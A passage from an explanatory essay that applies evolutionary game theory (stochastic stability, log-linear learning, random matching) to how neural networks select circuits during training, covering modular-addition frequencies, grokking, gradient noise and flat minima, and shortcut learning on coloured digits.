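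This explanation is untested and ignores that circles share weights, but it agrees with a result that McCracken and colleagues say they cannot explain. Their networks with one hidden layer and no embedding, which have two sets of weights, learned every frequency. Adding an embedding or another hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. In the network trained by He and colleagues, which also had two sets of weights, selection took place inside each neuron, but the network as a whole kept all 11 frequencies available at a modulus of 23.

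### What the fitted equations describe

Ding and colleagues first tried equations of the Lotka–Volterra type on the signals they had recorded during training. With 29 circles, each growth rate can depend on 435 products of two signals, counting squares. The equations matched the growth rates almost perfectly, but they had too many free coefficients, and the trajectories computed from them soon became unstable. A linear equation reproduced the trajectories much better:

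rate of change of xᵢ = αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal of circle i, and each α gives the effect of one circle on the growth of another. A version with most of these coefficients set to zero did nearly as well. With the coefficients that remained, some pairs of circles helped each other and others hindered each other.

The linear form also allows growth from zero. The competition equations rule this out, because every term in a species' growth is multiplied by its current size. In the restart experiments, frequencies with no initial signal reappeared, so other weights in the network can evidently create a circle that the embedding does not yet contain.

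But a linear equation cannot represent a choice between separate outcomes. With one circle, the rate b − cx is zero only at x = b/c, and if that point is stable, every start leads to it. With many circles, the rates are all zero at exactly one point, at no point, or along a continuous line or surface of points, so there are never two isolated resting points with a boundary between their basins. The fit also covers only the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps, after which weight decay dominates, and its coefficients come from runs whose survivors were already settled. The fit summarizes how the signals moved. The evidence for several equilibria comes from the doubling argument and from the fact that different runs kept different circles.

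### Races with and without interaction

A frequency can also lose without any rival holding it back. He and colleagues study this case in a two-layer network with small starting weights, trained on the complete table. Each frequency in a neuron has a strength α in the incoming weights and β in the outgoing weights, and the two waves are out of step by an angle D. Early in training,

rate of change of α = 2pαβ cos D

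rate of change of β = pα² cos D

where p is the modulus. D itself shrinks towards zero, and faster when the strengths are larger. No other frequency appears in these equations. If all the frequencies start with equal strength, the one with the smallest misalignment almost always comes to dominate the neuron.

Small advantages matter so much because growth accelerates. Once a frequency is aligned, its growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its strength. If two quantities start at 0.010 and 0.011 and each grows at a rate equal to its own square, they reach 0.1 and 1.1 after 90 units of time. The larger begins 10 per cent ahead and ends up eleven times the size of the smaller. At this stage the frequencies do not behave like players, because each one's growth is independent of the others. They interact later in training. When He and colleagues trained on 75 per cent of the table,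 weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron after the network had memorised the training pairs.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a race in which neurons affect one another's growth. With very small starting weights, most neurons stay dormant while they slowly grow. When one becomes large enough, it activates and reduces the error, and the remaining error determines how fast the dormant neurons grow. In a test with addition modulo 20, the code for each number combined three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves from strongest to weakest, so the data determined the order. When the inputs are arbitrary symbols, every frequency is equally strong in them, so the starting weights determine the order instead.

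### The clock and the pizza

Networks might also differ in how they use their circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms for the same task. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, as a person does to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. To do this, the network must multiply values from the two embeddings, which a transformer's attention layers can do.

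The pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers instead. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, exactly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4, and both midpoints fall on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network needs only to find the line nearest to the midpoint, for which ordinary neurons are enough. The score for an answer c is

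|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The clock algorithm gives only the second factor. The pizza algorithm's weakness is the first factor, which is zero when a and b are opposite each other. For example, the pair 1 and 7 has a different sum from the pair 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre.

Using several circles fixes this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with its attention held constant and found the pizza pattern. With one circle it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles 91.4 per cent. Three further circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main three, separated the pairs that were opposite on that main circle, but they contributed little to the final answers. A transformer with ordinary attention showed the clock pattern and got every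 sum right with three circles.

They then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. The pizza algorithm dominated when attention was weak and the clock when it was strong, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved towards stronger attention in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may have used both, and many networks did not have circular embeddings at all. In game terms, changing the strength of attention changes the payoffs, so this experiment can show that a different game has a different equilibrium. Selection by starting point requires networks with identical settings to end up with different algorithms.

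Later work disputes that there are two algorithms. McCracken and colleagues treat both as versions of one procedure, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of similar candidates and the correct answer is the one all the groups share. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape of each group's activity across all pairs of inputs. In hundreds of networks, with constant or ordinary attention, the first layer of neurons almost always formed the filled disc that comes from adding two positions, as in the pizza algorithm. A clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published formed the same disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the true clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

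Whether clock and pizza count as one mechanism depends partly on the level of description. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared still behaved differently when reduced to a few circles, and a shared shape in one layer does not remove that difference. But if the later account is right, they are poor evidence for two equilibria. The sets of frequencies are better evidence, because two networks can follow the same procedure and still use entirely different frequencies.

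## Selection by noise: long-run stability in games and in gradient descent

The frequencies that survive in a modular-addition network depend heavily on its starting weights. Continuing random errors can erase this kind of dependence. They eventually push a process out of any equilibrium, and in the long run it spends most of its time in the equilibria that are hardest to leave. Game theorists used this idea in the early 1990s to predict which of several equilibria will last. Gradient noise might act like these random errors during training.

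### Rare errors in a stag hunt

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread but random mutations can occur in every period. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied players who choose the best reply to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make mistakes. In both models, ongoing mutations or mistakes greatly reduce the number of equilibria that can last.

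Suppose ten people play the stag hunt, in which a hare is worth 3 and a shared stag is worth 4. In each period, every player makes one choice and plays it against all nine others. Players choose the best reply to what the others did in the previous period, but each has a small probability ε of picking the other option by mistake. Hunting stag is the best reply only if at least seven of the other nine hunted stag. Without mistakes, once all ten players hunt the same animal, they will keep hunting it forever, whether it is hare or stag.

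The group leaves the all-hare state only if eight players err in the same period. Each of the eight then sees seven others hunting stag, and in the next period everyone hunts stag. Seven errors are not enough, because each of those seven sees only six others hunting stag and goes back to hare. Leaving the all-stag state takes three errors. The seven players who did not err each see only six others hunting stag, so they switch to hare, and soon everyone hunts hare.

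There are 45 ways to choose eight players out of ten and 120 ways to choose three. When ε is small, the chance of leaving the all-hare state in a given period is therefore about 45ε⁸, and the chance of leaving the all-stag state is about 120ε³. Dividing one by the other gives the long-run odds of hare against stag:

120ε³ / 45ε⁸ = (8/3) × ε⁻⁵

With ε = 0.01, the population leaves the all-stag state after about 8,800 periods on average and the all-hare state after about 230 trillion. It spends roughly 26 billion times as long hunting hare as hunting stag, wherever it began.

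An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the process still spends a positive share of its time there as ε approaches zero. *Population Games* (Blume, 1995) traces the concept to 1990 work by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. In this example, only the all-hare state is stochastically stable. If a hare is worth 1 instead of 3, the two error counts swap and only the all-stag state is. The errors favour the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction, even if the other gives every player a higher payoff. In a game with two players and two options, the favoured equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

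### When costly errors are rarer

In the ten-player example, a mistake is equally likely whether it costs a lot or a little. Blume also analyses a rule called log-linear learning, which makes costly mistakes rarer. Players revise their choices one at a time, and the reviser picks each option with a probability proportional to

exp(payoff / τ)

where τ is the noise level. At τ = 0.25, a player makes a mistake that costs 1 about 1.8 per cent of the time and a mistake that costs 3 about six times in a million.

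In a potential game, this rule leads to a simple long-run result. If P is the potential, the odds of finding the players at combination A instead of combination B are

exp((P(A) − P(B)) / τ)

As τ approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time where the potential is highest. The two-player stag hunt has a potential of 0 when both hunt hare, −2 when both hunt stag and −3 when their choices differ. At τ = 0.25, the odds that both hunt hare rather than both hunt stag are e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1.

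The time needed to leave an equilibrium depends on how far the potential drops along the way. It drops by 3 on the way out of hare and by 1 on the way out of stag, so the waiting times grow roughly like e^(3/τ) and e^(1/τ), which are about 163,000 and 55 at τ = 0.25. The long-run odds, by contrast, depend only on the difference between the two drops.

When all players share one loss, the potential is minus that loss, so log-linear learning selects the state with the lowest loss. This would solve the coordination problem in the two-option version of the two-weight network, where one weight moving away from zero by itself adds only 0.045 to the loss. At τ = 0.05, a player makes this move in 29 per cent of its revisions, and the other player can then lower the loss by following. In the long run, the better state is about 3,300 times as likely as the zero state. In the game between a memorising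 and a generalising circuit with κ = 3, the rule would also favour the generalising outcome, which has the lower loss.

However, log-linear learning would spend equal time at each of the 29 equivalent sets of frequencies for the complete addition table modulo 59, because their losses are equal. It therefore does not predict which set a particular network will use. If the starting weights determine the set, the network has not reached the long run that the theory describes.

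### Gradient noise and flat minima

If gradient noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction, gradient descent with very small steps would behave much like log-linear learning. The long-run probability of any set of weights would be proportional to exp(−loss/T), where T depends on the strength of the noise. But the strength of real gradient noise varies with the weights and the direction. With squared error, the gradient for one example is the network's error on that example multiplied by how fast the output changes with the weights. So the noise shrinks as the errors shrink, and it is strongest in the directions in which the output, and therefore the loss, changes fastest.

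Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, used this structure to explain why training with small batches tends to end at flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights change. A network with one weight w and two training examples illustrates the effect. The loss on the first example does not depend on w, and the loss on the second is 15w², so w = 0 fits both perfectly. The average loss has a curvature of 15. With a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.5 at each step, and w shrinks towards zero. With batches of one example, each step multiplies w by either 1 or −2. The weight then grows in magnitude on average, and training leaves the minimum that full-batch gradient descent would have reached.

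For networks that can fit every training example, Wu and colleagues prove a general limit. With learning rate η and batch size B, training with the squared error can stay near a perfect minimum only if

sharpness ≤ (1/η) × √(B/μ)

Sharpness here is the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures in all directions. The number μ measures how strongly the noise concentrates in the sharp directions. With η = 0.1, B = 4 and μ = 1, the limit is 20, and increasing the batch to 64 examples raises it to 80. If a minimum is sharper than the limit, training moves away from it exponentially fast. The limit does not depend directly on network size, and in the paper's tests μ hardly depended on it either. For a convolutional network, a type used for images, μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of weights grew more than a hundredfold.

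This kind of selection differs from selection by mistakes in the stag hunt. A population that strays slightly from the all-stag state returns to it, and only an unusual run of mistakes leads the players to leave. Training moves away from a minimum beyond the limit after even the slightest disturbance, so no rare event is necessary.

Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, describe another effect, which also acts on stable minima. They modelled a long valley with steep sides and a nearly level floor. Because the noise is stronger across the valley than along it, the weights drift towards places where the sides are less steep, as if the loss included a penalty for sharpness. In one version of the model, the lowest point has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 8 across the valley, while the flattest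 points have a loss of 0.004 and a curvature of 7. Training ends at the lowest point when the learning rate multiplied by the noise strength is below 0.0005. Above that value, it moves towards the flatter points, and with far too much noise it fails to settle.

Noise can therefore select a solution that does not have the lowest loss, which log-linear learning never does in a game with a shared loss. A more basic difference concerns detailed balance, the condition that a process makes every move as often as its reverse in the long run. Blume shows that log-linear learning satisfies this condition exactly when the game has a potential. The process in the valley model violates it, because it keeps circulating around the solution more in one direction than the other. In this respect, the process behaves as if the game had no potential, even though the loss is a potential for the players' payoffs.

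### Exploration followed by freezing

In the valley model, training gradually drifts along a connected floor. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates movement between separate valleys. The team, which includes all three researchers from the 2022 study, trained a network on handwritten digits several times from the same starting weights. The runs ended at different solutions, and only the random choice of batches could have caused the difference. All the solutions classified every training image correctly, but the loss rose along the straight lines between them. The valleys may be less separate than this suggests, because a barrier on a straight line does not rule out a curved path with low loss.

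To find out when a run settles on one valley, Yang and colleagues saved copies of the network at many points during training and continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, each copy should slide to the bottom of the valley it is already in. Copies saved later ended at flatter solutions, with a lower loss on new images, than copies saved early. Copies saved after a certain time, which they call the freezing time, all misclassified nearly the same test images. In most settings, the freezing time had arrived by the time the network classified every training image correctly.

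They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batches of 10 to 500 images, with 20 runs per setting. Larger learning rates and smaller batches both strengthen the noise. They delayed freezing, with time measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, and led to final solutions that were more varied and, on average, flatter. Test accuracy changed little in this easy task, although the best of the 20 runs did somewhat better when the noise was stronger. A network can become flatter by redistributing weights between layers without changing its answers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the increase in flatness during the noiseless continuations. It does not explain why the copies saved later ended up flatter than those saved earlier.

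A simple model with two equally deep valleys reproduces these results. Early on, the barrier between the valleys is low and the weights cross it often. As training continues, the barrier grows and both valleys become flatter, which weakens the noise, until crossings practically stop. At any given stage, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley, because the weights can leave either one more easily. But stronger noise also keeps the weights crossing until a later stage, when the preference is greater, and this second effect is larger. The final choice depends on the balance between the valleys when crossings stop, not on the balance that an endless run at one noise level would reach.

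This is the most direct evidence for selection by noise, because the experiments hold the starting weights fixed. But it concerns whole solutions, since Yang and colleagues did not examine which circuits the networks contained. Networks in two different valleys may use different mechanisms or slightly different versions of the same one.

### Errors that depend on the state

The long-run prediction for the stag hunt assumes that mistakes are equally common in every state of the population. Bergin and Lipman (1996) drop this assumption in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If mistakes represent experiments, for instance, players should experiment less when they already earn the game's highest payoff.

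In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose the first option and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first gets 0 and the other gets 4. The second option is the better reply when more than 40 per cent of the others choose it, so with uniform errors it wins in the long run, even though players get less when they all choose it. If errors instead have probability ε when the second option is common but only ε^a when the first is common, the first option wins in a large population when a is greater than about 1.5.

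This can also reverse the outcome for the ten stag hunters. Suppose errors have probability ε^a when at least eight players hunt stag, and ε otherwise. The probability of leaving the all-stag state is then of order ε^(3a), and the probability of leaving the all-hare state is of order ε⁸, so all-stag is favored in the long run if a is above 8/3. With ε = 0.01 and a = 3, it is favored by about 37 to 1, whereas with uniform errors all-hare is favored by about 26 billion to 1.

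Bergin and Lipman prove that, for any long-run outcome of a process without errors and any model of how errors affect play, there are arbitrarily small error rates that make the process with errors settle arbitrarily close to that outcome. Norman (2003) notes in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that any strict Nash equilibrium of a game, one where every player would lose by switching, is therefore selected under some model of errors. Bergin and Lipman's proof needs error rates that shrink at different speeds in different states. If errors in one state are always a hundred times rarer than in another, the stochastically stable equilibrium stays the same, although that factor can still matter when ε is not very small.

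Gradient noise varies in just the way that matters. In the two-valley model, the noise in each valley is proportional to the valley's curvature, and the chance of escaping is roughly

exp(−barrier / (noise level × curvature))

apart from factors that vary more slowly. Suppose that two valleys have equal barriers but one has half the curvature of the other. Its chance of escape is then the square of the other's, so if the sharper valley has a chance of one in a thousand, the flatter one has a chance of one in a million. This is the case a = 2 in the example above. At a minimum that fits every training example exactly, the noise disappears altogether, and a run that arrives there stays.

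The theorem is a serious objection to applying results about uniform errors to neural networks. It defeats the argument that training must favour the mechanism with the larger basin of attraction because rare errors favour equilibria with larger basins. Blume finds that many error models select the same equilibrium in a game with two players and two options, provided that the odds of a mistake depend only on the payoff at stake and treat both options alike. That condition fails when two equally deep valleys have different noise. Norman also lists several later models in which errors vary with the state for economic reasons and the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected, but those reasons concern people and firms.

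The objection is weaker against theories built on gradient noise. Bergin and Lipman complain that economists had no model of where errors come from, which left the error rates unspecified. In training, the data, the batch size and the current weights determine the noise, and researchers can measure it. So noise can still select among solutions predictably, but predicting the outcome requires measuring the noise as well as knowing the payoffs.

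### The length of the long run

Even with uniform errors, the ten hunters would need about 230 trillion periods to leave the all-hare state at ε = 0.01. Larger groups can take a very long time even to reach the favoured equilibrium. Blume calculated how long 25 players would take when the favoured option becomes the best reply once 40 per cent of the population adopts it. If everyone starts with the other option, each player needs about a million chances to revise at ε = 0.1 and about a million billion at ε = 0.01.

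Norman builds on a theorem by Glenn Ellison, who showed that large changes happen sooner if they can proceed through a series of nearly stable states. If a change takes eight simultaneous errors, each with a probability of 0.01, the wait is on the order of 10¹⁶ periods. If there is a nearly stable state halfway, and leaving it in either direction takes four errors, the wait falls to the order of 10⁸. By analogy, noise should further favor mechanisms whose parts are useful separately.

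Even the million-step run of Power and colleagues is short by these standards, and the digit networks stopped moving between valleys well before their training ended. Engineers also commonly lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the noise and makes a late escape less likely. Stochastic stability is therefore the wrong basis for predicting where a finished network ends up. The two-valley model is a better one because it accounts for how the barriers change and when movement stops, but using it requires knowing much more about the training run.

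The outcome of a finite run also depends partly on the starting weights. If the barriers between frequency sets in modular addition become high early in training, noise will be unlikely to move a network from one set to another, and the strongest initial frequencies will tend to survive. A noise-based rule and a rule based on starting weights can therefore both hold for the same network, at different stages of training.

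### One batch moves every circuit

In the stag hunt, an error switches a player to a different choice, and players err independently. Gradient noise instead moves all the weights by a small amount with each batch, and these movements are correlated because they are computed from the same examples.

Counting errors shows how unlikely a change is only if the errors are independent. Three independent errors with a probability of 0.01 each occur together once in a million periods on average. If the three players always err together, the same event occurs once in a hundred periods. Gradient noise can also move many weights together, so how likely it is to cause a change depends on the height of the barrier and the direction of the noise, rather than on the number of circuits, neurons or weights that would have to change.

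Correlated noise can also fail to select between circuits. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, the memorising and generalising circuits give the same scores on every training example. If training adjusts the two circuits' strengths directly, any batch produces the same data-loss gradient for both. Gradient noise then raises or lowers both strengths by the same amount, so it cannot by itself shift the balance between the circuits, though weight decay can.

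Noise can change the relative strength of two circuits if they behave differently on some training examples. If one is right on an example where the other is wrong, a batch containing that example strengthens the first relative to the second, and a batch without it may do the opposite. Two real circuits whose outputs agree may also differ in how sensitive those outputs are to small changes in their weights, and noise could then favour the less sensitive circuit. In both cases, the noise acts on the circuits' weights and does not come from mistakes the circuits make.

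### Ranking solutions by loss and volume

Bayesian statistics can rank solutions without following the path of training. It gives each set of weights a probability proportional to its plausibility before any data times exp(−n × loss), where n is the number of training examples and the loss is averaged over them. For a shared loss, the second factor matches the formula for log-linear learning with τ = 1/n.

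However, a solution includes the many nearby sets of weights that work almost as well, so its total probability depends on how much volume they occupy. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures this with the local learning coefficient, λ. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within δ of the minimum shrinks like δ^λ as δ approaches zero, apart from a slowly varying factor.

For one weight with the loss w², the loss stays below δ when w is between −√δ and √δ. This range is 2δ^(1/2) wide, so λ is 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the width is 2δ^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d weights has λ = d/2, and each weight that has no effect on the loss lowers the total by 1/2. A small λ therefore means a simple solution, one that pins down few combinations of weights. λ also differs from sharpness, since the losses w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2 although the second is a hundred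 times as sharp.

Adding up the probability around a solution gives its free energy, which for large n is approximately

free energy = n × loss + λ log n

The solution with the lower free energy has the higher total probability, and a difference of F in free energy means odds of e^F to 1. If two solutions fit 1,000 training examples equally well but one has a λ of 40 and the other a λ of 50, their free energies differ by 10 × log 1,000, or about 69, so the simpler solution is 10³⁰ times as probable.

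A difference in loss can reverse this. If the more complex solution's average loss is 0.02 lower, it gains 20 from the first term at n = 1,000, which is not enough to make up the 69. But the first term grows in proportion to n, while the second grows only with log n. The two solutions are level at about 4,200 examples, and beyond that the complex one is soon strongly favored. With enough data, the solution with the lower loss is always favored, and λ matters only when the losses are equal or nearly equal. Even then, λ cannot always separate the solutions. Sets of frequencies that doubling turns into one another have the same λ as well as the same loss, because doubling only moves weights from one number to another.

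### Which solution the Bayesian rule favours in grokking

Memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so grokking is a natural test for λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) separates the question of which solution the Bayesian rule prefers from the question of when training moves there. Because the number of examples stays fixed during training, the formula ranks the solutions but does not predict when training will move from one to the other.

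They trained two-layer networks on modular addition, with hidden neurons that square their total input, and estimated λ repeatedly using only the training data. In the main experiment they averaged 100 runs with a modulus of 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs improved, while accuracy on the training pairs hardly changed. The total curvature of the loss followed a similar path until grokking ended. After that, λ kept falling, meaning the network became simpler by that measure, even though the curvature increased.

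Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these don't establish that the generalising solution is simpler. For a memorising network whose first layer stays at its random starting values, λ is at most pK/2, where p is the modulus and K the number of hidden neurons. For a typical generalising solution, λ is K(3p − 1)/2. In the main experiment the formulas give about 27,000 and 81,000, so the generalising solution has the larger figure. The two figures are not really comparable, because the first formula treats only the outgoing weights as adjustable, and a generalising network may effectively use fewer than K distinct neurons. The measured final λ did grow in proportion to both p and K, as the second formula implies. The claim that networks move from a more complex solution to a simpler one therefore depends on the measured curves.

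Those curves cannot show that gradient noise caused the move. The networks trained on small batches, which made their gradients noisy, but they also had a little weight decay, which could have caused the same move. Other networks have grokked with full-batch updates, which have no minibatch noise. Cullen and colleagues say the link between the Bayesian ranking and the path of gradient-based training is still incomplete.

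Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy predicts how long a network takes to go from memorising to generalising. In chemistry, the Arrhenius law says that a reaction's duration grows exponentially with the energy barrier it must cross. By analogy, the logarithm of the time between memorising and generalising might depend linearly on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The fitted line sloped in the expected direction, but free energy explained little of the variation in time. A second test used 60 very small networks that reorganise their features in several steps. This time the line sloped the opposite way, but the slope reversed again when the steps were detected by a different method,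 so Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

Weak results are not surprising, because the test used the free-energy difference between the start and the end instead of the height of the barrier. In the two-player stag hunt under log-linear learning, the equilibria differ in potential by 2, but the time to leave hare depends on the drop in potential of 3 along the way. Another game could have the same difference and a far higher barrier. Lakkapragada lists developing a method to estimate these barriers in neural networks as future work.

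## Shortcuts against correct features as an explicit game

Most of the evidence on gradient noise concerns whole solutions. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Xiayang Li, Kuo Gai and Shihua Zhang apply stochastic stability to competition between two mechanisms. In their model, a network can classify images using a shortcut feature, an easy cue that only correlates with the label, or a core feature, which determines the label. They conclude that full-batch training selects the shortcut, while small-batch training selects the core feature.

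Their test case is Colored-MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the network must decide whether each digit is below 5. Ninety per cent of the digits from 0 to 4 are red, and 90 per cent of those from 5 to 9 are green. Colour therefore gives the right answer for 90 per cent of the images, while the digit's shape gives it for all of them. Colour also accounts for more of the variation between images than the two digit classes do (about 25 per cent against 17 per cent), and the network learns it first. A green 3 is a conflicting example because its colour and shape point to different answers.

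### Training examples as players

The players are the training examples, not the circuits. Li and colleagues assume that early training has already produced two separate subnetworks, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each example has either the core strategy, which pushes the weights in a direction that mainly trains the core subnetwork, or the shortcut strategy, which mainly trains the shortcut subnetwork. An example's payoff is the fall in its own loss after an update, or zero if it was not in the batch. The strategy with the higher average payoff then spreads to more examples.

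The payoffs depend on three numbers. The amount of training that the core subnetwork has received so far is w₁, and the amount that the shortcut subnetwork has received is w₂. The third number, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly an example's push affects the other subnetwork. Leaving out a common factor, the payoffs are:

| | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
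|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 1 + γw₂ − w₁ | −γ(1 + γw₂ − w₁) |
| Shortcut strategy | γ(1 − w₂ − γw₁) | 1 − w₂ − γw₁ |

Each entry is the error that the example still has, multiplied by how well its push agrees with the update. With γ = 0.3, w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, for instance, the table becomes:

| | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 0.99 | −0.297 |
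| Shortcut strategy | 0.201 | 0.67 |

If a share p of the examples uses the core strategy, those examples get 0.99p − 0.297(1 − p) on average, and the rest, which use the shortcut, get 0.201p + 0.67(1 − p). The core strategy does better only when p is above about 55 per cent. In the two stable equilibria, either every example uses the core strategy or every example uses the shortcut. The core equilibrium is payoff-dominant because 0.99 is more than 0.67. But the shortcut equilibrium is risk-dominant because, at an even split, the shortcut averages 0.44 and the core strategy averages 0.35. The two kinds of dominance can favour different equilibria in this two-by-two table because each example has its own loss.

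The core strategy has a higher payoff because the network learned the shortcut first, which left more error to remove on examples that use the core strategy. Its correctness doesn't affect the payoff. If the network had learned the core feature first, the shortcut could be the payoff-dominant strategy.

The shortcut's safety also depends on an assumption about which strategy harms the other. With γ = 0, the core strategy would spread from any share above 44 per cent, so it would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Li and colleagues assume that the two strategies push at right angles to each other, which means that one must harm the other's subnetwork while the other helps. They assume that the core strategy does the harm. If the shortcut strategy did it instead, the core strategy would spread from any share above about 32 per cent at the same values of γ, w₁ and w₂, and would be safer.

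### Why the size of the batch matters in the model

In full-batch training, every example's payoff depends on the mix of strategies in the whole training set. Li and colleagues add a small probability ε that an example switches strategy at random. Their Theorem 11 states that, as ε approaches zero, all the examples use the shortcut in the long run, whatever strategies they started with. With the payoffs above and 1,000 examples, leaving the all-shortcut state takes 551 simultaneous switches, while leaving the all-core state takes 450. The shortcut wins because its state is harder to leave, which is also why hare wins in the stag hunt.

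The theorem requires that, for some β between 0 and 1, the following hold throughout training:

w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1 − β and w₂ − w₁ ≤ 2γβ/(1 − γ²)

The printed statement has w₁ − w₂ in the second condition, but the proof uses w₂ − w₁, and the algebra needs it.

Theorem 12 covers small batches. Each round randomly divides the examples into batches, and an example's payoff depends only on the mix of strategies in its own batch. Suppose 4 of 12 examples use the core strategy. In a full batch of 12, they get 0.13 each and the others get 0.51, so the core strategy declines. If the examples are split into three batches of four, all four core examples land in the same batch with probability 1/165. They then get 0.99 each while the others get 0.67, and the core strategy spreads.

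A few shortcut examples in a population that mostly uses the core strategy cannot gain in the same way. Their payoff never exceeds 0.67, while most core examples still get close to 0.99. The number of switches needed to leave the all-core state therefore grows with the training set, whereas the number needed to leave the all-shortcut state depends on the batch size. For batches of 128 and the payoffs above, the formulas in the proof imply that 515 switches are enough to leave the all-shortcut state, and that leaving the all-core state takes more than 515 once the training set has about 1,000 examples. So if the core strategy is payoff-dominant, w₁ + w₂ is at most 1 and the training set is large enough, all examples use the core strategy in the long run.

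### Random matching in the stag hunt

Economists had already found this reversal. *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) studies players who meet at random and adjust according to how well each strategy actually did. As errors become rare, the players settle on the equilibrium with the higher payoff for everyone, even if the other equilibrium is risk-dominant.

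The stag hunt shows why. Suppose ten hunters pair off at random, hunt once, then all switch to whichever animal gave the higher average payoff. If everyone hunts hare except two hunters who hunt stag by mistake, those two have a 1/9 chance of being paired together. If they are, they get 4 each while the others get 3, so everyone switches to stag. If each had instead hunted with all nine others in turn, the two would have averaged only 0.44. Two errors are enough to leave the all-hare state in a group of any size, but leaving the all-stag state takes three errors among ten hunters and 21 among a hundred.

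The result depends on the number of players. Miękisz shows in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that it can fail in very small groups. With four hunters, a single hare hunter gets 3 while the three stag hunters average 2.67, so one error is enough to leave the all-stag state. The result also fails in large enough groups if players revise their strategies one at a time and the error rate is fixed. The population then mostly plays the risk-dominant strategy, because the average payoff over many random pairs is almost the same as the average over everyone. If all the players revise together, they still mostly play the payoff-dominant strategy.

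This is a problem for Theorem 12 because training sets are large and Li and colleagues' strategy-spreading rule changes the number of core examples by one at a time. With 60,000 examples in batches of 128, the chance that a given group of 128 lands in one batch is less than 1 in 10³⁹⁰. This rarity doesn't matter in the theorem because the error rate approaches zero while the number of examples stays fixed, so even the rarest grouping eventually happens. In any realistic run, nearly every batch would contain roughly the same mix as the whole training set, and the shortcut would keep its advantage.

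### The evidence from coloured digits

Li and colleagues trained a fully connected network on Colored-MNIST with full batches and with batches of 128. Both versions reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images. They then compared the directions in which individual images pushed the weights. After full-batch training, the images separated clearly by colour and the digit classes were somewhat mixed, whereas after small-batch training the digit classes separated well and the colours were mixed. Accuracy on new images was 97.10 per cent with full batches and 98.06 per cent with small ones. In further runs, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

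These differences are in the predicted direction, but the test accuracies do not show two networks at opposite equilibria. The new images had the same link between colour and label as the training images, so a network that used only colour would have scored about 90 per cent. Even if all the errors were on conflicting images, the full-batch network classified at least 71 per cent of those images correctly, and the small-batch network at least 80 per cent. Both networks therefore relied mostly on shape. Their accuracies differ by only about one percentage point, with no measure of variation between runs.

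To test for separate subnetworks, they froze a trained network and retrained only its final layer, once to recognise the digit class and once to recognise colour, with a penalty that pushed as many of the new weights as possible to zero. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit classifier used three and the colour classifier used a different one. But the penalty selects a small set of neurons even when many others carry the same information, and the test does not show whether the two features have separate pathways in earlier layers.

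LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give better support for the assumption, though in an artificial task. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the core feature), and the third number is a shortcut that usually agrees with the label. When the share of examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label stayed constant as the lists grew longer, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learned the core feature, kept the shortcut, and split into two subnetworks with no neurons in common.

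### Where the model departs from training

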